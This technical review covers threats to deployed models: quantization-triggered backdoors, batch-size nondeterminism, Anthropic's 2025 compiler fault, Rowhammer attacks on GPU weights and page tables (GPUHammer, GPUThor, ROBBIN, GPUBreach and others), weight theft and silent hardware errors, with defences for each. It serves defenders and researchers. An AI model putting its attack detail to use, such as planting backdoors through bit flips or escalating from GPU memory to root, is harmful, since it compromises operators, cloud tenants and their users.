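The attack works on image classifiers as well as language models. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an earlier version on image classifiers, in which the backdoor still needed a trigger in the image. After quantization to 8 bits, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. As a defense, *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) corrects the weights for the shift that quantization introduces. The backdoor's success rate fell steadily as the correction got stronger.

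### Answers that depend on other people's requests

Some changes occur without an attacker or any change to the model file. Even when a server always picks the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times under these conditions. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

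Researchers disagree about why the additions happen in a different order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to GPU thread scheduling. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for the normal running of a language model, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same bits. It argues instead that kernels divide their sums according to batch size. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums, but in a small one some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits a single sum among several of them. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which users can't see, so the answers seem to them to vary at random.

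The evidence for this explanation is strong. When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the faster of two versions of this fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Many operators would probably not accept that slowdown, but the company had not yet put much effort into making the kernels faster.

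Small differences matter most when a model writes long answers, because one changed token influences all the later ones. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of GPUs and in batch size. With bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with zero for 32-bit arithmetic. In one example, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, close enough for a rounding difference to reverse their order. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 bits, which saves memory and keeps most of the stability.

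An attacker can also use the batch size as a trigger. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave a digit classifier extra neurons whose sums depend on the order of addition. On a GPU with PyTorch, one of their networks classified 98.11% of digits correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time, although the digits themselves contained no trigger.

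### A compiler fault in Claude

In August and early September 2025, a fault involving XLA, the compiler that prepares models for Google's TPU chips, made some answers from Anthropic's assistant Claude worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline in quality to this fault and two other bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other was a configuration error that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

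Claude calculated the probabilities of the next token in bfloat16, but the compiler could carry out some operations in 32 bits, which the chip handles faster. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it deployed new code meant to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround.

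The workaround had hidden a second fault. To save time, Claude used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. The same code worked correctly on a CPU, so a test there would have missed the fault.

The fault was also difficult to reproduce, because a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company confirmed that the compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not say what share of requests was affected.

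Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and moved more operations to 32-bit precision, with a small loss of efficiency. It also announced that it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve its users.

### Testing the deployed version

Operators need to test the quantized and compiled model their users will receive, on the intended chip and inference server, with realistic numbers of simultaneous requests. A publisher's test results and signature apply only to the original files. After testing, the operator can record a hash of the finished program and repeat the tests whenever the compiler, driver or server changes.

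The choice of inference software can greatly change a model's results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on the same GPU with six different programs. One model solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems with Hugging Face's Transformers and 61.87% with Ollama. Ollama by default penalised repeated words and added an extra token to the start of the prompt. The model did much better once the researchers corrected these settings, so rounding was not the main reason for the gap. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, so the result of a safety test with one program may not hold for another. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) attributes roughly 39% of the variation that users see with default settings to the choice of inference software.

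Comparing average accuracy before and after deployment can miss changes in individual predictions. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, the average stays the same. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) therefore compared individual predictions from 180 text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. Changing the batch size changed no labels with 32-bit arithmetic, but with bfloat16 it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from some labels to others. A content filter that blocks anything above a fixed score could make a different decision after such a shift, even if the most probable label stayed the same.

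The largest source of changed labels in that study was padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. Changing the amount of padding changed about 10% of the labels. All of the changed labels came from models that had the filler before the text and counted each word's position from the start of the filler. More filler gave every real word a different position number, so the model received a different input, which extra precision would not have corrected. Numbering only the real words removed the problem.

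A quantization backdoor like the one in the translation models affects ordinary messages, so tests on the deployed version can catch it, but only if the test messages mention friends and enemies. The attack is designed to preserve overall translation quality, so a general quality score could easily miss it.

Backdoors with a trigger are harder to catch because a random sample of inputs is very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the original and deployed versions agree on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way, but they could still disagree on every input that contains the trigger. A test can also miss a backdoor, or an accidental fault, that appears only with a particular chip, compiler or batch size.

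Formal verification covers all inputs within a defined range instead of a sample, but Szász and colleagues point out that existing verifiers analyse an idealised network with exact arithmetic. A verifier might prove, for example, that no change below a certain size can alter the label such a network gives an image. When they tried several leading verifiers on their own networks, every one missed the backdoor that depended on numerical precision and the best hidden of those that depended on the order of addition. A proof could cover the deployed network if the verifier followed the same order, precision and rounding as the real program. The operator would then have to keep all of these fixed, which is difficult for a service like Claude that runs on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA.

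## Bit flips and wrong arithmetic in hardware

Hardware faults can change a deployed model's behavior after it has been tested, even if the software has no mistakes. A memory cell can lose its value and alter the model's weights, or a processor can return a wrong result from correct weights. Some of these faults happen by accident, and an attacker who runs a program on the same machine can cause others.

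### What one flipped bit does

In half precision, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, while flipping the lowest fraction bit barely changes it. The direction of the flip also matters. Trained weights are nearly always smaller than 2 in magnitude, and half-precision numbers that small have a 0 in the highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 turns 0.01 into about 655. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 makes a weight smaller. For example, flipping the second-highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 0.002, which rarely matters in a sum of a thousand products.

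A single huge weight can spoil everything the network calculates after it. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 products and normally gets about 1. If one of its weights becomes 32,768 and the matching input is 0.1, that product alone is about 3,277. The neuron passes its result to every neuron in the next layer, where a neuron with a weight of 0.01 for this input adds about 33 to a sum that would otherwise be around 1. That whole layer then depends mostly on one faulty number and very little on the picture or text the user sent.

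Transformers normalise values between layers by dividing them all by a common measure of their size. This doesn't repair the damage, because the faulty value shrinks to an ordinary size while the others shrink to almost nothing. Some flips do less harm. For example, if the faulty result is negative, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes it.

### Rowhammer

GPU memory is a type of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. To read from a row, the memory has to activate it, which copies the whole row into a buffer. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly. GDDR6, the memory in many workstation GPUs, refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds.

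Activating a row slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows. If a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge to flip. Doing this deliberately is called Rowhammer. Attackers only read their own memory, so the memory maps that keep programs apart do not stop them from changing somebody else's data.

Many memory chips have a defence called target row refresh. A small circuit detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a few rows at a time. An attacker can therefore activate many decoy rows as well, so that the circuit fails to track the row used in the attack.

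In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first successful Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. The weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row. The memory allows about 500,000 activations per bank in one refresh period, roughly 40 times that number, so ordinary refreshing could not have prevented the attack.

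### GPUHammer's effect on image classifiers

The researchers found only eight bit flips in the four banks they attacked. They used four of these against five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. A vulnerable cell stays in the same place, so each flip always hit the same bit position within a weight. Two of the four hit the highest exponent bit, and the other two hit fraction bits.

Either exponent flip ruined all five models. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one and to 0.02% with the other. The test images belonged to 1,000 categories, so random guessing would have been right about 0.1% of the time. With either fraction flip, ResNet50 still classified 80.24% of the images correctly.

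These figures are the worst result of 50 attempts, which took about 30 minutes per model. In each attempt, the flip hit a different, randomly chosen weight. But with one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. None of the flips hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, but Lin and colleagues expect a longer search to find some that do.

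The attack needs a shared GPU. The attacker and victim took turns on the same card, and both programs' data stayed in memory throughout. The attacker also had to get the victim's weights placed on a vulnerable memory cell, which was possible because a popular memory manager immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program that requests it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature would have prevented the attack by giving each tenant separate memory channels, which keeps their data out of the same memory bank.

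The same method produced no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100. This is weak evidence that those GPU models are safe, because individual chips differ and the researchers tested few cards. According to the project's website, GPUHammer, GPU memory is soldered in, so researchers can't swap memory modules as they do with CPUs.

In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a flipped one, according to The Hacker News (2025). On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of 48 gigabytes, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. This overhead is modest for stopping an attack that can make a model useless, but it was high enough for ECC to be off by default on many cards.

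### How ECC repairs one error and misses three

GPUs use codes that correct any single flipped bit and detect, but can't correct, any two. A Hamming code for four data bits shows how this works. It numbers the bits from 1 to 7, puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
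- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

For the data 1011, the check bits are 0, 1 and 0, and the seven stored bits are 0110011. An eighth bit makes the total number of ones even. The first seven bits contain four ones, so the eighth bit is 0.

When the memory reads the word back, it counts the ones in each group again. If a single bit has flipped, the numbers of the groups with an odd count add up to its position. For example, a flip in position 6 makes the counts in groups 2 and 4 odd, and 2 + 4 = 6. The eighth bit distinguishes one flip from two, because one flip makes the total number of ones odd and two flips leave it even.

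| Flipped positions | Groups with an odd count | Total number of ones | What the memory does | Data it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Even | Nothing | 1011 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back | 1011 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | Even | Reports an error it can't correct | None it can vouch for |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | Odd | Flips position 4 | 1100 |

Three flips make the total odd, just as one flip does. In the last row of the table, the counts match those that a single flip in position 4 would produce, so the memory flips that bit, which was correct. The word then has four wrong bits but passes every check. The memory records a successful repair, but the program receives 1100 instead of 1011.

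### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

ECC could repair the flips in the 2025 attack because they were so rare that two were very unlikely to fall in the same protected block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made flips far more common. Earlier GPU attacks activated the dangerous row no more often than each decoy, but GPUThor activates it much more often and still gets past target row refresh.

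The researchers attacked four memory banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank. NVIDIA does not disclose its error-correcting code (ECC), but the researchers infer that it uses one byte of check bits to protect each 16-byte block of memory. They therefore counted how often two or three flips fell in the same block. The first three columns of results come from tests with ECC off.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Results with ECC on |
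|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | Not tested |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | Not tested |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent one |

GPUHammer had produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000. The rate on the A5000 is close to the 550,000 per gigabyte that the strongest attacks on CPU memory have achieved.

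The inferred block size may not be quite right. These codes need at least nine check bits to detect every double error in 16 bytes of data, one more than a byte holds. Either NVIDIA's code differs from the researchers' description, or some double errors look like single errors and the memory miscorrects them.

With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and made the card unusable until a reset. If each recovery takes about 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud data centre, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After each uncorrectable error, the card also replaces the affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. Within 18 hours, the attack had used up one bank's spares, and the card marked itself as defective.

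Even with ECC on, Lin and colleagues also corrupted the A6000's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach, and gained full control of the host computer. Finding suitable memory cells took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. Double errors worked only with it off, because the GPU stopped the attacker's program about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error.

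Press accounts make these results look broader than they are. The three smaller cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let the researchers turn ECC on, and the 387 double errors come from tests without it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that ECC was on both when the attack took over the host on all four cards and when the researchers saw the 387 errors. The article also gives one forced reset every two hours instead of every hour. It says the researchers found no flips on GDDR7 memory, but the paper lists no card with GDDR7 among those tested.

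The cards that showed no flips were an A10, an RTX 3080 Mobile, an RTX 4090, an L4, an L40, several workstation cards of the later Ada generation, and an A30. The RTX 4090 has GDDR6X memory, and the A30 has HBM2, a stacked type common in server GPUs. Memory type alone does not explain the difference, because the A10 has the same memory type (GDDR6) and processor design as the A6000. The researchers suggest that the cards without flips may have a different form of target row refresh. They tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards, so they could have missed a few weak cells elsewhere.

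Tests so far suggest that the server GPUs that run most large models are harder to attack, but whether the attack can work on them remains unknown. Since the A100, these GPUs can respond to an uncorrectable error by stopping only the affected program, which makes it harder for an attacker to shut out other users. According to the paper, a triple error could still give an attacker control of the host, because the A100's ECC has the same basic limits. But neither study produced a flip on an A100, and the newer method was not tried on one. Newer server memory also corrects errors inside the memory chip, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically. This correction could hide single flips from researchers without preventing triple ones.

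NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises the new notice. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now alongside using the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. It also recommends data-centre products where security matters most. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

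Operators can detect an attack by monitoring the count of corrected errors, which should rise sharply before double or triple flips appear because single flips are far more common. However, that counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple error doesn't trigger a row replacement. A lasting solution needs new hardware, such as codes that correct several flips or memory that counts how often each row is activated. Until then, giving each GPU to a single tenant prevents attacks on other tenants' data, but it doesn't stop that tenant from attacking the host.

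### Planting a backdoor with the available flips

Ruining a model is easier than planting a backdoor in it. Flipping the highest exponent bit of almost any weight may be enough to ruin the model, but a backdoor needs particular changes that work together. Early backdoor attacks assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them needed 84 and 12 chosen flips in a small image classifier.

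An attacker has far less choice of bits in real memory. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and a given cell usually flips in only one direction. Computers assign memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. If the vulnerable cells are spread at random and half flip each way, a chosen bit would flip in the needed direction in about 1 of every 4,000 pages. An attacker who can choose among 262,000 pages would have about 65 suitable pages for the weight. If the backdoor needs two particular flips in the same page, only 1 page in 16 million would work, and the attacker would probably find none.

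Hammering also flips the other vulnerable cells in the page. An earlier attack, OneFlip, needs only one chosen flip in the whole model, but these extra flips can make it fail. When Roy and colleagues ran it on three DDR4 memory modules, the kind used with CPUs, it worked well on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells. On the module with the most, the trigger worked only 66.7% of the time, and a small classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from about 90% to 64.2%.

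ROBBIN builds the backdoor from flips that the memory can produce. The attacker first maps the module's weak cells. The method then estimates, for each page of weights, which physical pages have flips that would push the model towards the attacker's label. It tests the most promising placements in software with all their flips, including the unwanted ones. If a placement makes the trigger work more often and accuracy stays above a set limit, the method keeps it and moves on to the next page. Finally, the attacker moves the weights to the chosen pages and hammers them.

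In tests with two classifiers, the trigger worked about 90% of the time on all three modules, and accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. The flips account for only part of the trigger's success rate. The trigger was a patch covering about a tenth of the image, designed to mislead the model. On one module, before any bits were flipped, it already produced the attacker's label in 62% of cases with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. The flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

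*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) applies the method to a computer whose CPU and built-in GPU share memory. The attacker's program runs on the CPU and corrupts weights that the GPU then uses. Timing is the main difficulty, because the weights must be in the right pages before the GPU gets access to them, and the flips must happen before the GPU starts computing. The attacker therefore pauses the victim's program twice, once to move the weights and once to flip their bits.

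Across six combinations of model and number format on one Intel computer, the trigger worked 88.9% of the time on average. Average accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 86.3%. The largest drop was 11 percentage points, which an operator who tracks accuracy could notice. The attack also assumes a lot of access, because on Linux an ordinary program can pause another only if both run under the same user account. An attacker with that access often has easier ways to interfere with a model.

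Both attacks leave the model file untouched, so a signature on the file remains valid, and reloading the model removes the backdoor. To detect the backdoor, the operator must check the copy in memory. Wang and colleagues hashed the loaded weights just before the GPU started work and compared the result with a hash of the original. This took 206 milliseconds for 24.3 mebibytes of weights. At the same speed, a 14-gigabyte model would take nearly two minutes, which is acceptable at startup but not for every request. A flip that happens after the check goes unnoticed until the next check.

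An operator can also keep weights out of vulnerable pages. In ROBBIN's tests, this restored normal accuracy and left the attacker with only the effect of the patch. But vulnerable pages made up 7.1% of the tested memory on the best module and 60.9% on the worst, so excluding all of them can make much of the memory unavailable for weights. Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the pages with the most flips, though an attacker could adapt to that. Neither ROBBIN nor BridgeHammer flipped bits in a graphics card's own memory or targeted a language model.

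### Silent errors without an attacker

Hardware errors also occur on their own. Radiation can flip a bit once and leave no lasting damage. A manufacturing defect or ageing can make a processor miscalculate repeatedly, sometimes only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures, so the chip may pass its usual tests. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no error message.

ECC does not detect wrong arithmetic. If a faulty processor multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory stores the 7 with check bits that match it.

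Large training runs are particularly exposed because they use thousands of chips for weeks and combine their results. Commonly, each machine calculates a gradient from its own share of the data, and all of them update their weights with the average. If one of *N* machines makes an error *e*, the average is wrong by *e*/*N*. With 1,000 machines, an error of 0.001 shifts the average by a negligible 0.000001, but an error of 32,768 shifts it by about 33, enough to damage every copy of the model. Many training programs cap the size of each update, which limits the damage from a huge error, but the capped update still points almost entirely in the wrong direction.

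Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) gives one of the few public counts of silent data corruption. In 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to this cause. That is one every nine days, or roughly one for every 400 years of GPU time. In its first Gemini report (2023), Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two, a similar frequency on different chips. At Meta's rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have one such error about every day and a half. The true rate is probably higher, because these figures can include only detected errors.

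Most such errors may do little harm. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines known to make silent errors. The errors in the gradients were mostly small, but the models still ended up with different weights, and in some cases the loss suddenly jumped. Engineers can see a jump and return to an earlier saved copy of the model, but a slow drift is harder to notice because nobody knows what the correct weights would have been.

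The most direct check is to repeat a calculation on another machine and compare the results. Google used repeated calculations to find faulty chips during Gemini's training, and also tested idle machines. But repeating every calculation doubles the computation, and the comparison is simple only if working machines produce the same bits. If they add numbers in different orders, two correct results can differ.

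Checksums are cheaper for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. Take the input (1, 2) and a weight matrix with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct output is

(1 × 5 + 2 × 7, 1 × 6 + 2 × 8) = (19, 22)

and its two numbers add up to 41. The program can get the same total from the sums of the two rows, 11 and 15, because 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If a fault changes the 8 to 12, the output becomes (19, 30), which adds up to 49, and the program knows that something is wrong. With 4,096 columns instead of two, the check adds only one multiplication for every 4,096.

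The program must calculate the row sums while the weights are still correct. The check then catches wrong arithmetic and weights that flip later, whether by accident or through Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues list checksums among the possible defences against deliberate flips. The check has to tolerate small differences because rounding also makes the totals disagree slightly. It would therefore catch an error as large as GPUHammer's exponent flips but usually miss a changed fraction bit.

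### Deliberately altered chips

Someone involved in designing or manufacturing a chip could also build in a fault on purpose, known as a hardware trojan. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *A2* by making a small working processor with a tiny hidden circuit. The circuit gave a program full privileges after the program repeated an unusual series of operations, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. A similar circuit in an AI chip could in principle change a model's results when the circuit detects a certain pattern of numbers, and neither a signed model file nor a correct compiler would prevent this. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a hardware trojan in a commercial AI chip, but buyers can't easily rule one out, because they can test only a small share of the possible inputs and usually can't inspect the circuits.

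## From GPU memory to the whole machine: page tables, drivers and containers

A flipped bit in a weight damages one model, but one in a page table, which records where a program's data is in memory, can give an attacker access to every program on the GPU and then to the whole computer. Flaws in the driver, or in the software that starts containers, can give an attacker the same access without any hardware fault.

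### How a shared GPU keeps programs apart

Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations. Each process has its own page tables for this translation, so two programs can use the same virtual address and reach different data. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in their own memory.

The translation works page by page. Take pages of 4,096 bytes and the virtual address 20,500:

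20,500 = 5 × 4,096 + 20

This address refers to byte 20 of page 5. If the table entry for page 5 contains the number 1,000, the hardware goes to byte 20 of physical page 1,000. A single flipped bit can change 1,000 to 1,016. The program then reads and writes physical page 1,016, whoever owns it, because the hardware does not check whether the driver wrote that number.

The part of the driver that runs in the operating-system kernel creates and fills in the page tables. An ordinary GPU program can't edit them, because none of its page-table entries point to the memory where the tables are stored.

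A GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory directly. Each page table entry therefore has an aperture field that determines whether the page number refers to GPU memory or main memory. The IOMMU limits the GPU to the parts of main memory that the operating system has assigned to it, mainly the driver's buffers. Without the IOMMU, a page table entry on the GPU can point to any part of main memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, which the computer uses when it starts.

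### GPUBreach: from one flipped bit to the host

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer against the page tables of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the card that GPUHammer had attacked a year earlier. The attacking program had permission to run code on the GPU but no special privileges.

The attacker first has to get a page table into a place that Rowhammer can reach. Hammering affects only nearby rows, and the driver puts the first page tables far from users' data. When that region is full, the driver takes a new 2-megabyte region from the memory it also uses for data. But the first region is hard to fill with the usual 2-megabyte pages. Each entry takes up 16 bytes, so 2 megabytes of tables hold 131,072 entries, which describe

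131,072 × 2 MB = 256 GB

of memory, and the card has only 48. With 4-kilobyte pages, the same amount of table space describes just 1 gigabyte. The researchers obtained such small pages through unified memory, a feature that moves data between the CPU and GPU automatically. They could then steer a new page table onto a weak memory cell that they had found beforehand.

Next, the attacker's program hammers the neighbouring rows until a bit flips in one of its own page table entries. The changed entry usually points to an invalid page or another user's data, so the program tries again until the entry points to one of its own pages. It then frees that page and gets the driver to put another of its page tables there. The program can now edit that page table as if it were ordinary data, and by writing new entries it can read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

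To reach the host computer, the attacker writes a page-table entry whose aperture field refers to main memory. If the IOMMU is on, it blocks access to everything except the driver's buffers, but the attack can still work through them. A management processor on the GPU uses one of these buffers to send messages to the driver. The driver's developers had assumed that nothing else could write there, so the driver did not check whether a message's stated length was plausible. A forged message made the driver write past the end of a buffer in the operating-system kernel and replace addresses that the driver used later. The researchers could then change values in kernel memory, including the one that recorded their program's privileges, and they gave themselves root access. They found dozens of other places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it.

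University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the whole attack takes less than 20 seconds. That figure presumably excludes the search for a suitable weak cell. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, the search takes 21.9 hours with an earlier technique and about 1.1 minutes with GPUThor, the team's stronger Rowhammer method.

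### Stolen keys and weights

Lin and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to all of the GPU's memory can, for example, steal secret keys from a program that uses cuPQC, an NVIDIA library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A key stays in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, while copying the entire memory takes more than 10 seconds. The researchers therefore worked out in advance which pages the key might occupy, about 100 in all. When a change in free memory showed that the victim's program had started, they copied only a few megabytes. They recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges (4.4%). Programs exchange keys often, and if attempts are independent, an attacker who watches 100 exchanges has about a 99% chance of recovering at least one key.

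Language-model weights are an easier target because they stay in memory while the server runs. The researchers copied the weights of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in about a minute and a half. They compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros, with those of four known models. Every model they tested matched its own family best, with similarity scores from 0.97 to 1.00, although the Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2. Such a match identifies the base model that a company has fine-tuned. The researchers did not rebuild a working model from the copied weights, but knowing the family would help a thief do so because it reveals the network's design.

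### One altered branch in a shared library

The third demonstration changed code instead of data. PyTorch and other frameworks use NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication. Its GPU code contains branches, instructions that make a program continue at a different point. Lin and colleagues counted 5,436 branches in the code they examined. Altering branches at random for 24 hours achieved nothing useful, but they disabled large parts of the library, then smaller ones, and found a single branch whose removal ruined the results.

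With that branch removed, all five image classifiers tested did no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.28% to 0.10%, and that of AlexNet, the least accurate of the five, fell from 56.68% to 0.12%. The models' running time changed by less than 7%.

One change to the cuBLAS code in GPU memory can harm several models, because they all use that code to multiply inputs by weights. The models give wrong answers even though their weights are correct, so hashing the loaded weights, which can expose a Rowhammer backdoor, does not detect the change. The model file's signature and the library's file on disk also remain valid, because the attacker has changed only the library's copy in GPU memory.

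Lin and colleagues call the tampering undetectable to users who can't inspect the code on the GPU, but a model that gets almost everything wrong would fail the first few test questions, even though the cause may be hard to find. Checksums for matrix multiplication would also catch many wrong results, as long as unaltered code calculates them. The researchers looked for the branch that did the most damage, but an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would need a much subtler fault. They also tested only image classifiers. cuBLAS contains different code for different sizes and types of matrices, so the same branch might not affect a language model.

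### How far the result extends

GPUBreach requires a GPU with suitable bit flips, error correction (ECC) turned off and unified memory available. The attacker must also be able to run code on the GPU, which a customer renting GPU time or a malicious program on a private computer can do, but someone who only types questions into a chatbot can't. For the final step, the attacker must learn certain addresses in the operating-system kernel, which the researchers assume is possible through other known leaks.

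These conditions are realistic for some rented machines. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers offering A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The conference reviewers noted that the team had produced bit flips and carried out the complete attack on only one GPU. That evidence is narrower than the claim by Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, that GPUBreach "affects every GPU user".

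The step from the GPU to the operating-system kernel applies more widely because it exploits missing checks in the driver. It worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The researchers also tested it by simulating a bit flip on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, neither of which had shown any real flips. Anyone who finds another way to control those GPUs' page tables could use the same flaw to attack the host. NVIDIA responded to the disclosure by saying it might update its Rowhammer notice, but new advice on memory errors would not add the missing checks to the driver.

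### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other teams published attacks on GPU page tables at about the same time. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable, so the problem is not limited to one defective card. The team produced an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank, compared with two in GPUHammer.

The number of flips matters because most of them are useless for this purpose. Only 16 of the 128 bits in a page table entry can redirect it to a suitable place. The attacker's rows must also be close to the page table but in a different 2-megabyte block, which Hu and colleagues expect in at least 37.5% of cases. The share of usable flips is therefore at least

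16/128 × 0.375 ≈ 4.7%

In practice, 9.2% of flips were usable, because flips often occurred farther from the hammered rows than this calculation assumes. Even at the higher rate, GPUHammer's eight flips would have included fewer than one usable flip on average.

Like GPUBreach, GDDRHammer redirects a page table entry so that the attacker can edit a page table. The attacker then changes the aperture field and can read or write any part of main memory. The attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the time the researchers spent mapping the weak cells. The target program printed the address of its secret, so a real attacker would need more time to find data worth stealing.

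GeForge corrupts a page directory, a higher-level table whose entries point to page tables. This can make the GPU use a page table the attacker has forged. According to the project page *GPU Memory Exploits*, if the IOMMU is off, GeForge also gives the attacker a root shell, a command line with full control of the computer.

Turning on the IOMMU blocks GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, because neither attack exploits a driver flaw to get past it. The IOMMU does not protect other tenants on the same GPU, whose prompts and weights are in the GPU's memory. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody has observed Rowhammer attacks outside research.

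### What each protection stops

| Protection | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| GPU page tables | One program reading another's memory in normal operation | An attacker who corrupts an entry |
| ECC | The single bit flips behind GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge | Several flips in one block, as in GPUThor |
| IOMMU | Direct access to most of main memory | Theft or tampering within the GPU, and forged data in the driver's buffers |
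| Checks in the driver on data from the GPU | GPUBreach's step into the operating-system kernel | Theft or tampering within the GPU |
| Keeping page tables far from users' data | Most attempts to hammer a page table | Bit flips in weights and other data |
| Authentication codes on page table entries | Use of a corrupted entry | Bit flips in weights and other data |

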